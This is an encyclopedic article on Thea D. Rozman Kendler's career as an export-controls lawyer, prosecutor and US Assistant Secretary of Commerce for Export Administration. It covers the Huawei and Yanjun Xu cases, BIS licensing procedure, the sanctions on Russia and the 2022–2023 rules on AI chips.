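# Thea D. Rozman Kendler: Career and Record as US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration

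## From export-controls lawyer to Senate confirmation, 2001 to 2021

Thea D. Rozman Kendler is an American lawyer who served as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from December 2021 to January 2025. She ran the office that writes the US rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses and decides which shipments may go ahead. Its work during her tenure included the controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine and the limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. She had spent the previous twenty years in the same specialty, first at a law firm, then as a government lawyer advising on the rules, and then as a federal prosecutor.

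### Export controls and the bureau that runs them

Export controls are rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A thermal camera, for instance, can help a firefighter or a sniper. The State Department licenses most American arms exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Companies apply to BIS for a license, and other departments help decide whether to grant it.

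An under secretary heads BIS, with two assistant secretaries below. Kendler led Export Administration, which handles regulation and licensing. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Welcomes Bureau of Industry and Security Assistant Secretaries*, its technical staff control exports of dual-use and military items, analyze the effects of the controls and support the US defense industrial base. Its head also chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), which settles disputes between departments over license applications. Export Enforcement is a separate arm, with special agents and analysts who investigate violations. This division matters for judging Kendler's record because her arm handled chip export licenses, while Export Enforcement handled smuggling.

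The bureau takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. ECRA also sets out the policy BIS must follow, and Kendler later relied heavily on that policy statement when senators questioned her. Under the act, BIS writes and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which items need a license, and for which destinations, users and uses.

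Two instruments in the EAR recur in her career, and the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei is the standard example of both. One is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a special license. BIS added Huawei in 2019, which restricted what the company could buy from the United States. But a factory in a third country could still make the part Huawei wanted, perhaps with American machines.

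The Foreign Direct Product rule addresses that gap by extending US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened it for Huawei in August 2020. Kendler explained to the Senate in *Questions for Ms. Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2021) that a foreign-made item now needed a license if it was the direct product of certain software or technology under BIS jurisdiction, or if it was made with equipment that was itself the direct product of certain American technology or software. So a chip made in Asia by an Asian company, from a design with nothing American in it, might still need a US license before it went to Huawei if the factory used such equipment.

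### Education and first posts

Kendler earned her undergraduate degree from Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs, with certificates in East Asian Studies and Chinese Culture, according to *Thea Kendler*, her official Bureau of Industry and Security biography. She then earned a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania, where a federal language grant paid for further study of Chinese. She has also studied Japanese and Russian.

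She began working on export controls in September 2001, in the international trade group of a global law firm. In 2004 she moved to the legal office that advises BIS, where she stayed until 2014 and rose to senior counsel. She advised both arms of the bureau, the officials who wrote rules and issued licenses and the agents who pursued violators. Her time there included the first years of Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's effort to move less sensitive military items from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's.

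From 2014 she was a trial attorney in the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the Justice Department's National Security Division, which prosecutes spies and people who ship controlled goods without a license. In Kendler (2021), *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler*, she described her work there as dismantling procurement networks, countering intelligence threats and deterring the theft of trade secrets from American industry. Of the cases already public, she said she was particularly proud of the prosecutions of Huawei and of a Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted the secrets of an aviation company in Ohio.

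### The Huawei prosecution

The case against Huawei began in 2018 in federal court in Brooklyn. Prosecutors initially accused the company of misleading banks about its business in Iran, which it conducted through an affiliate called Skycom. Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and prosecutors unsealed an indictment the following month.

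In February 2020 a grand jury returned a much broader indictment, with 16 counts. The Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* set out the new theory that Huawei had for decades built its business partly on technology taken from American competitors. Prosecutors alleged that it took intellectual property from six US companies, including source code for internet routers, antenna technology and robot testing technology. Huawei allegedly broke confidentiality agreements it had signed, hired competitors' employees and directed them to take their former employers' material, used professors as go-betweens, and ran a bonus program for staff who brought in rivals' confidential information. The indictment also covered business in North Korea as well as Iran, which internal documents allegedly called "A9" and "A2".

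The most serious new charge was racketeering conspiracy, under a law that Congress wrote with organized crime in mind. Prosecutors must show that the defendant agreed to run an enterprise through a pattern of crime, not just that it committed separate offenses. Kendler was referring to this charge when she told the Senate that she was proud of having charged Huawei with "operating as a criminal enterprise", as well as with trade-secret theft and fraud against international banks.

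The Justice Department named eight attorneys as in charge of the Huawei prosecution in 2020. Kendler was one of two from her section, and the other six came from the US Attorney's office in Brooklyn and a money-laundering unit. The department did not say how they divided the work. The law firm Mayer Brown gave her more credit when it announced her as a new partner, writing in *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025) that she had "led investigations and prosecuted cases", including Huawei's. This is consistent with a senior role on a large team but does not prove that she directed it.

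Meng fought extradition for nearly three years. In September 2021, the month of Kendler's Senate hearing, she returned to China under a deferred prosecution agreement, in an exchange that also freed two Canadians held by China. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The case against the company took another five years. In April 2026 prosecutors narrowed it with a new indictment, and the judge moved the trial to September (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Huawei racketeering trial delayed to September after US unseals trimmed-down case*). On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026), the verdicts cover violating Iran sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, and also apply to three subsidiaries.

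But the jurors acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, called racketeering the most serious charge. They quoted Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, who called the acquittal a "profound rejection" of the government's story of a corrupt company. The defense had argued that prosecutors strung together isolated misconduct by a few of Huawei's more than 200,000 employees, and that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027 and could bring penalties in the billions of dollars, according to Sisak and Neumeister. But Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, quoted an analyst who doubted that the verdict would slow the company down.

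The verdict partly matched what Kendler had told the Senate. Jurors accepted the accusations of trade-secret theft and bank fraud but rejected the accusation of a criminal enterprise. It is hard to credit or blame her personally for either outcome, because she had left the Justice Department almost five years before the verdict and the case went to trial on a different indictment from the one her team had announced.

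### The extradition of Yanjun Xu

Her other example was the smaller case of Yanjun Xu, which had a more clear-cut result in court. Xu was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said that from at least December 2013 he identified experts at aviation companies and had them invited to China, often on the pretext of giving a university lecture, with their travel covered and a stipend. While the guests were at dinner, Xu's colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms.

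The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how Xu targeted GE Aviation, near Cincinnati. He wanted the company's composite engine fan module, which no other firm had managed to copy. An employee received an invitation in March 2017 to give a talk in China, gave it two months later and met Xu there. The FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as the employee. In January 2018 Xu asked for details of the system specification and design process and, with GE's cooperation, received a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information. In February he asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer and proposed a meeting in Europe. He arrived in Belgium on 1 April 2018 with cash and photographs of the employee, and the authorities arrested him.

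Belgium extradited him that October. The four counts were conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government), and conspiracy and attempt to steal trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officer Charged with Economic Espionage Involving Theft of Trade Secrets* lists Kendler as one of four prosecutors, two from the US Attorney's office in southern Ohio and two from her section.

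She told the Senate she was proud of "charging and obtaining the extradition" of Xu, the first Chinese government intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. Her listed role is consistent with the charging. Others also contributed to the extradition, which the department credited its Office of International Affairs with securing, and it thanked the Belgian authorities for their help.

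A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts on 5 November 2021, between Kendler's hearing and her confirmation, and the court sentenced him to 20 years on 16 November 2022. By then Kendler was at Commerce, and another attorney from her old section was listed among the government's counsel. In November 2024 (on the 22nd, according to PolitiFact), less than seven years after Xu's arrest, President Biden commuted his sentence to time served but left the conviction in place. *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Biden, 2024) required Xu to leave the United States and stay out, and reserved the power to restore the full sentence if he broke the terms. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that Biden granted clemency to Xu and two other Chinese nationals to secure the release of three Americans held in China.

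In both cases, the accused had allegedly bypassed the legal channels for getting American technology. At BIS, she would deal mostly with companies that applied for licenses.

### Nomination and hearing

In 2021, President Biden nominated Kendler to a post vacant since July 2020, when Richard Ashooh, its last confirmed holder, resigned. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which oversees BIS, held her confirmation hearing on 21 September 2021. Alan Estevez, the nominee for under secretary, to whom she would report, appeared with her. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, much of it in logistics and acquisition. The committee's chair, Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, introduced Kendler by citing her work at the Justice Department and her years as counsel to BIS.

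In her opening statement, she took the conventional position that the United States should lead in export controls, use "all available tools" to keep technology from users who would turn it against American interests, and manage the competition with autocracies responsibly. She said her family's history motivated her public service. Her grandfather had fled Poland on the eve of the Nazi invasion, and the family had come to the United States as refugees after the war.

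According to the trade lawyer Jeffrey Snyder, Kendler said at the hearing that she "wouldn't hesitate to impose unilateral controls, if necessary," to keep American technology from abusers of human rights. A unilateral control is one that the United States applies alone, and specialists have long argued over whether such controls work. If a foreign supplier sells the same product, the buyer goes there instead, so the American company loses the sale and the control achieves little. If no foreign supplier exists yet, a strict control may encourage one to emerge.

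### What she told the senators in writing

After the hearing, committee members sent written questions, and her replies are the fullest record of her views before she took office. She wrote that she had taken an active part in drafting them, with help from Commerce Department staff and other agencies. Many sentences open with "my understanding is" and describe the policy at the time, so her own opinions can be found only where she added to those descriptions.

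Most of the questions on controls came from Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania, the committee's senior Republican. He asked whether she would work with allies, especially governments with semiconductor suppliers, and her reply was the closest her answers came to a program. Kendler first quoted ECRA, in which Congress had declared multilateral controls the most effective kind. These are controls agreed through the export control regimes, standing groups of countries that set common lists of sensitive goods. Where the regimes could not deliver what the United States needed, she said, BIS should work "on a plurilateral basis with likeminded countries", meaning in a smaller group outside the formal regimes, and should keep up direct talks with the countries that supply the technology. She also wanted allies to coordinate their licensing policies with Washington's and to consider BIS's lists of suspect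 parties in their own licensing decisions.

Toomey asked what criteria she would apply to unilateral controls, citing machine tools, commercial space and commercial thermal imaging as industries where he said strict American rules had helped foreign competitors grow. She again quoted ECRA, under which unilateral controls are generally less effective against widely available items and should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. She added that such controls should be tied directly to important concerns of that kind and used when effective joint controls "cannot be achieved". Her reply is consistent with her remark at the hearing, but it contains little detail on criteria. She put acting with allies first and did not specify how long to wait for them or how much lost business would count against acting alone.

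Kendler's most developed reasoning concerned foundational technologies. ECRA requires BIS to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies that matter to national security. Foundational technologies, unlike emerging ones, are already in use, which makes them awkward to control. Kendler pointed out that because they are in production, foreign companies often make them too, so a new American control would accomplish less. She also noted that some candidates might be technologies the multilateral regimes had once controlled and then released, often because countries outside the regimes were selling them widely. She therefore made her own case for restraint, calling foreign availability "an important consideration" and saying that changes should be "carefully calibrated".

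Toomey observed that in three years BIS had done nothing on foundational technologies beyond requesting public comment in August 2020, and asked whether Kendler had found an explanation. She replied that she had not worked at the bureau since ECRA became law and lacked the information to judge. She promised to make the task a priority and listed the three factors that the act requires officials to weigh: development of the technology abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

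In her answers about Huawei, Kendler almost entirely restated existing policy, and she said that she was relying on public information. Toomey asked what would make her more or less likely to approve a license to export to the company, and she named no factors. She wrote that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy reviewed every such application. They decided case by case on items that could support equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G and 3G. For everything else they applied a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it.

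Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether the Foreign Direct Product rule had been effective in cutting Huawei off from critical technology. Kendler described how the rule worked and called it "an important tool", but did not say whether it had been effective. When Toomey asked whether the country needed stronger penalties for companies like Huawei, her reply was about outreach to exporters and cooperation with allies. Her caution is noticeable because she had helped to indict the company, but nominees of both parties write this way, and as a prosecutor with a case still pending she had an additional reason to.

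She said a little more about technical standards. American companies had grown nervous about working in standards bodies with firms on the Entity List, since sharing technical information there might count as an export. Toomey cited Nokia, which had suspended its work in one such body, the O-RAN Alliance. Kendler wrote that taking part in standards work was important to national security and that the department was already preparing to clarify the rule.

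The senators also sought commitments on oversight. Toomey asked for a yes or no on whether she would comply fully with his requests for information. She promised to "work diligently to respond", consistent with the obligations of the executive branch, and pointed to the section of ECRA that keeps license applications confidential. She said she understood that BIS honored requests for such material when they came from the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction. She did not commit to the quarterly classified summaries of control decisions that he proposed. She answered only "Yes" to two other questions, agreeing to consult industry and, except in extraordinary circumstances, to support giving companies a chance to comment on new rules and time to comply.

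The Senate confirmed Kendler unanimously on 14 December 2021, and she took office on 20 December. Matthew Axelrod, her counterpart at Export Enforcement, started eight days later.

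## Running the licensing office and the controls on Russia, 2022 to 2024

After Kendler arrived, her office mostly decided whether to allow individual sales. In a 2022 interview for the Commerce Department's *Women's History Month*, she said the job came down to asking of each transaction, "do we or do we not let this go?" In her first speech in office, *Opening Remarks by Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration Thea Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), she told Massachusetts exporters that BIS avoided restrictions that hurt American industry "unless there are real national security benefits".

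### How an application moves through the system

If an American company needs a license to sell an industrial laser to a manufacturer in China, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the item, the buyer, the other parties to the sale and what the buyer will do with the laser. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations then gives BIS nine days to check the laser's classification and ask for anything missing. BIS can decide some cases alone, but it sends most to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

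Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear ones and State at foreign policy. A department that recommends denial must cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

Kendler (2023), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told the Senate Banking Committee that reviewers consider the technology, the country, the company that will use the item, the other parties and the intended use. One of the main factors is the risk of diversion, in which the item goes to a user, country or purpose other than the one in the application. The laser's buyer might be a real factory that also supplies the Chinese military, or a front that resells whatever it receives. In 2023 she said that BIS denied applications with evidence of a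 substantial risk of diversion. A year later, without explaining the change, Kendler (2024), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, said more softly that such applications faced a presumption of denial, which an exporter can in principle overcome.

If the departments disagree about the laser, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair is a Commerce civil servant who hears all four departments and, in most kinds of cases, decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the ACEP, which Kendler chaired. There the four departments decide by majority vote. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, explained in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that a tie leaves the civil servant's decision in place. So Kendler could not approve or block a sale by herself at this stage. A department that loses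 at the ACEP can appeal to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and then to the President.

Few cases get that far. In a 2024 speech, which the trade newsletter WTTL published in edited form, Kendler said her office had processed nearly 40,000 applications in 2023. The Operating Committee heard 614 of them, the ACEP reviewed 45 and the review board none. The ACEP saw roughly one application in 900, though Kim noted that its rulings guide officials on similar cases later. The government generally keeps these discussions confidential, even from the applicant, so outsiders cannot check how Kendler voted.

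BIS can respond to an application in one of three ways. It can approve the sale, often with conditions. It can notify the company that it intends to deny the license, giving its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider, and the company then has 20 days to respond. Or it can return the application without action, for instance because it could not get information it needed. A return is not a ruling on the sale, and a company that tries again starts from the beginning.

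### What the China figures can and cannot show

Kendler gave the Senate Banking Committee two years of statistics on applications to export to China.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications reviewed for China | 5,064 | about 4,494 |
| Share of all applications | about 13% | about 11% |
| Denied or returned without action | about 26% | about 30% |
| Average processing time, China | about 90 days | about 92 days |
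| Average processing time, other countries | 43 days | about 31 days |

The average wait for China had been 76 days in 2021. In her 2024 statement, Kendler presented the long waits as a sign of care, saying that BIS put a full review of intelligence and public information ahead of speed. She also attributed part of the delay to increasingly complex applications, especially for electronic components, and she was asking for money to replace old computer systems. An average of 92 days does not necessarily breach the EAR's 90-day limit for resolving a case, because the limit excludes time spent on steps such as checking a foreign buyer or waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

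She qualified the refusal rates, saying that companies "generally do not waste time or resources" applying for licenses they expect BIS to refuse, and that many drop a sale after reading the bureau's guidance. Applications for China fell by 26.2% between 2021 and 2022 and another 10.7% the following year.

The figures are seriously limited because they leave out every sale that a company abandoned before applying. They cannot measure how much trade the rules stopped. They also cannot measure how strict the officials were, because a strict policy that everyone understood would produce few hopeless applications and a high approval rate. The share of applications denied or returned rose from 26% to 30%, but the number was roughly 1,300 in both years. The share rose because the number of other applications fell from about 3,750 to about 3,150.

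The statistics also combine denials with returns, and they count a license for a cheap component the same as one for a shipment worth millions. They could not show whether House critics were right to think the bureau too lenient toward China.

### Reorganization and the case for money

In 2024 Kendler reorganized Export Administration. She promoted her deputy, Matt Borman, to the new post of principal deputy assistant secretary and put two deputies under him. The deputy for strategic trade handled licensing, outreach and training. The deputy for technology security handled analysis, including research on whether controls were effective and the search for emerging and foundational technologies, a search she had promised senators she would prioritize. The bureau had historically concentrated on writing regulations, but she wanted it to study whole fields of technology.

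She also created an International Policy Office, under Borman, to deal with allied governments individually and in small groups. Its staff could analyze a country's position without limiting the work to one technology or one formal export control regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security still listed both deputy posts and the international office after she had left and David Peters had taken over Export Enforcement from Axelrod.

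The bureau's funding did not rise with the new posts. Kendler told the committee in July 2024 that Congress had held it at $191 million for two years. Exports under BIS licenses had risen by about 222% in a decade, and the bureau was processing more than 42,000 licenses a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013. She called the growth in licenses nearly a doubling, but it is a rise of about 60%, and her own count for 2023 was slightly lower. Her stronger point was that licensing staff still relied on a system from 2006, and enforcement staff on one from 2008.

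Senate investigators went to see these systems in August 2024. According to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, licensing officers could not sort their cases, and the oldest always appeared first. They could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". To assemble a full set of records, several analysts ran overlapping searches, exported the results to Excel and compared their spreadsheets. Officers could not mark a case as related to the Russia sanctions.

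Kendler asked for modern systems, commercial data, more technical experts and more work with allies, but her written testimony included no cost estimates. Bureau officials told the Senate staff in a briefing that BIS needed about $100 million for IT, either at once or as $25 million a year for four years. The bureau also wanted about $75 million more in its annual budget.

### Controls on Russia

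At her first public appearance, on 28 January 2022, Kendler advised companies in Russia to "think about current events" and investigate their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Drafting Foundational Tech Rules, Prioritizing Multilateral Controls, New BIS Official Says*. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, and BIS put new controls into effect the same day.

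The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a license for anything in seven of the ten categories of the bureau's control list, including electronics, computers, telecommunications, lasers, and marine and aircraft equipment. Some of these items, such as civil aircraft parts, had not needed a license for Russia before. BIS would refuse most applications outright, which is stricter than a presumption of denial. It kept case-by-case review for a few purposes, including flight safety, humanitarian needs and the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies. It also used the Entity List to tighten restrictions on 49 Russian military end users.

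The United States could not have cut off Russia's imports alone. Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, said that the United States supplied about 5% of those imports, and that it and the allied countries together supplied roughly half.

BIS used the Foreign Direct Product rule to control goods made abroad with American technology, and Kendler said that it had never before applied the rule to an entire country. The first of two versions covered all of Russia and applied when a foreign manufacturer knew that the goods were going there, but it exempted low-technology goods. The second covered Russian military end users and included low-technology goods other than food and medicine. BIS would refuse every license application under the second version.

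Governments could exempt their companies from both rules by adopting substantially similar controls of their own. BIS exempted 32 countries at the start: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A German factory would then follow German and EU rules instead of applying to BIS for a license. Kendler said the exemption took account of complaints BIS had gathered from industry in 2021 that the reach of American controls discouraged European companies from working with American ones. The exemption also gave governments a practical reason to join the coalition, which by 30 March had 33 countries besides the United States.

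She had described this "plurilateral" method to senators in 2021, and Russia's position in the formal regimes made it hard to avoid. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and by 2024 it had held up new controls there for two years.

The partners later extended the controls to ordinary goods. BIS puts low-technology products that are not on its control list into a single residual class, so the list can't be used to distinguish useful goods, such as bearings, from other ordinary products. The coalition instead used tariff codes, which customs officers around the world use to identify goods. The partners also shared trade data, agreed on priorities and jointly pressed other countries to stop diversion. By July 2024, BIS required a license for every item in 22 chapters of the tariff code, and the administration had added 925 parties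 in Russia, Belarus and elsewhere to the Entity List over the war. BIS had also listed addresses in Hong Kong that served shell companies.

### Who led the response

The Commerce Department's 2022 interview called Kendler the "policy leader" on the Russia controls. The profile was flattering and came from her own employer, but its description has some support because BIS had no confirmed under secretary when the controls took effect. On 7 March the Aerospace Industries Association (2022) was still urging Senate leaders to confirm the nominee, Alan Estevez. The Senate confirmed him on 31 March, as Freifeld (2022) reported for Reuters, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) welcomed him to the department in an announcement on 19 April.

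For the first weeks, Kendler was the bureau's senior confirmed official on policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022) quoted Kendler, Secretary Gina Raimondo, and Raimondo's deputy, Don Graves. Kendler also traveled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin with Treasury officials to assemble the coalition.

Kendler shared the credit in her own account, saying that Borman spent the following week in Brussels and brought the two sides to "final common ground". The working group through which Washington and the EU discussed export controls dated from the autumn of 2021, before she took office. The President announced the measures, and Raimondo and Graves outranked her at Commerce. "Policy leader" reasonably describes her role within BIS in February and March 2022, but it does not mean that she devised the government's strategy.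 Once Estevez arrived, she again had a superior inside the bureau.

### American chips in Russian weapons

Five weeks into the war, Kendler reported that American exports of the newly controlled items to Russia had fallen by 99% in value, a figure that covered only direct shipments. She also cited Ukrainian government reports that two big tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign parts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, relying on research by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, later found that the controls hampered Russia at first, but that its imports of battlefield goods had largely recovered to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. Traders in third countries were buying the goods and sending them on to Russia.

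At a hearing in September 2024, the subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said that four American chipmakers had made over 40% of nearly 2,500 components recovered from Russian weapons. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the companies (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) replied that such chips tend to be many years old. Many of the recovered chips may be that old, and controls imposed in 2022 could not have stopped those. But the chips' age does not explain why the four companies' exports to Armenia, a known transit point, were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021.

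The staff report of December 2024 blamed both Congress and the bureau. Congress had kept the bureau's budget essentially flat since 2010, after inflation. This limited end-use checks, in which officials visit foreign buyers to see whether they have the goods. BIS had 11 officers abroad to carry out these checks. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it made 1,304 checks related to Russia, but only five in Armenia and none in Georgia, both transit countries.

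Several criticisms concerned enforcement, which was Axelrod's side of the bureau. The EAR allows BIS to charge a company with a "knowing" violation if the company was aware of a high probability of one, but the staff wrote that BIS had never done so. Axelrod had said in January 2024 that bigger fines were coming, and 11 months later BIS had announced none. Officials told the staff that such cases take time.

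In the bureau's public reply, which dealt only with money, Commerce spokesperson Charlie Andrews said that it worked "diligently around the clock" on a stagnant budget and would be better equipped with more resources (Madhani and Boak, 2024, *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia*). The staff agreed about the budget, but more money alone would not have resolved their complaint that BIS was leaving existing powers unused.

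The criticism closest to Kendler's own responsibilities concerned what BIS required of chipmakers. The bureau published advice on guarding against illegal exports, but it did not require chipmakers to follow any of it or to submit to outside review. From fiscal year 2022 to May 2024 it reviewed the compliance plans of just four semiconductor-related companies, all of which took part voluntarily. None of the four big chipmakers fully followed the bureau's advice. Officials acknowledged to the staff that they had the authority to make such measures compulsory. They preferred cooperation because manufacturers and distributors work differently, and because companies could act on a specific request faster than BIS could write a regulation.

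The staff's findings partly support this, since the four chipmakers responded quickly when BIS asked for something specific. But the argument justifies flexible details better than it justifies having no minimum standard. A short rule could have required every large chipmaker to have an outsider test its program once a year and left the design to the company. Changing the EAR would have involved Kendler's superiors and other departments as well as her own office. The staff report names Axelrod repeatedly but does not mention Kendler.

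## Rules on advanced AI chips, October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to the chips used to build AI systems and to the machines that make those chips. The United States issued this rule alone, whereas dozens of governments had adopted the Russia controls together. The rule also applied to products that mostly went to civilian customers. Kendler defended it at congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024.

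Assistant Secretary of State Eliot Kang said at a January 2024 hearing that the State Department had worked with BIS on both the 2022 rule and its 2023 revision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the hearing as *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024).

### The six measures of October 2022

Kendler described six measures to the Senate Banking Committee in May 2023, three of which dealt with finished chips. BIS required a license to send China certain chips for advanced computing and AI, or products containing them, such as servers. It also required a license for chips and other items going into Chinese supercomputers, and it tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. The Foreign Direct Product rule extended these measures to certain chips made abroad. Without that rule, the measures would have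 achieved little, because a Taiwanese company manufactures the chips of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market.

The other three dealt with China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS controlled exports to China of certain tools essential for high-end production. It required a license to send any item under its jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, to a Chinese factory making advanced processors or memory, and it required Americans to get a license to support such a factory. It also controlled items that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

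### Why the 2023 revision caught a permitted chip

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once.

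Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16, or 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was essentially the same processor with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992 but fell below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to them without a license.

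For a year, Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800, which had the same processing power as a chip that BIS had restricted. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, and the A800's processing score was then enough to require a license.

BIS also added a "performance density threshold" to preempt future workarounds, as Kendler (2023) told a House subcommittee that December. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, to do the work of one large one. Density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 now needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. Nvidia's L4 scores about 1,940, far below the 2022 threshold, but the revised rule covered it because its area is only about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.6.

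BIS set up a notification process for certain chips at or near the thresholds. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping, and officials then decided whether to require a license application. Kendler said the notices would also help BIS understand potential workarounds. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside this process too, because it scores 2,368 and the lower tier began at 2,400 for a chip of its density.

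The revision also required a license to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Previously, a Chinese company could have tried to get the chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. BIS also extended the license requirement to additional countries from which, Kendler said in January 2024, chips might be diverted to China.

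### Her case for the controls

Kendler based her argument on AI being a "quintessential 'dual-use' technology", a phrase she took from a national commission on AI. She said armed forces could use AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and for radar and jamming. Governments could use it for facial recognition in surveillance that violated human rights. In January 2024 she gave the House a more specific example, modeling hypersonic missiles.

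Export controls generally try to allow civilian uses of a product while blocking military ones. Kendler argued that China had made this unworkable through military-civil fusion, a strategy that deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programs. She added that Chinese companies had little choice but to help when the government demanded it. If officials cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, they have to restrict sales of the product to the whole country, as the chip thresholds did.

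She maintained that the controls were still narrow. She said that BIS took a "scalpel approach", restricting key technologies without unduly interfering with trade that did not harm national security, and that the administration had no interest in decoupling the US and Chinese economies. The chip thresholds fit this description, since they did not restrict most of the semiconductor trade. The factory and equipment measures fit it less well, because the first covered any item under BIS jurisdiction and the second was directed at a whole Chinese industry.

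China's government said the controls had an economic aim. In December 2022 it brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization, arguing that Washington was stretching the definition of national security to protect its own lead. Kendler rejected the charge, telling senators that BIS had "focused solely" on national security and foreign policy. But she defined security broadly. At a hearing on 25 July 2024, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2024), she said that "part of national security is U.S. technological leadership". Under that definition, slowing a rival's chip industry can be a security measure, so her distinction between security and economic motives is hard to maintain.

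### Costs and allies

At the same hearing, Tim Scott cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that he said had found lower profits, job losses and a $130 billion financial loss among American companies. The $130 billion was a fall in the stock-market value of affected suppliers, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, raised another concern from the study, that the controls might push Chinese firms to develop the technology themselves, and asked Kendler how to strike the balance.

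Kendler replied that BIS struggled with this question every day and that national security came first. She sought to limit the cost by restricting only the most advanced chips and acting with other supplier countries. She said that controls imposed by the United States alone were "damming half the river" and might lead foreign manufacturers to design American components out of their products. In 2023 she had credited the image to Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS.

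The October 2022 rule did not meet that standard at first, because the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, had not yet adopted matching controls. Both did so later, and Kendler called their controls comparable to the American ones. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, thought progress had since slowed and asked when the United States would use the Foreign Direct Product rule to secure compliance. Kendler called using the rule "a heavy measure" and offered to discuss the circumstances with him.

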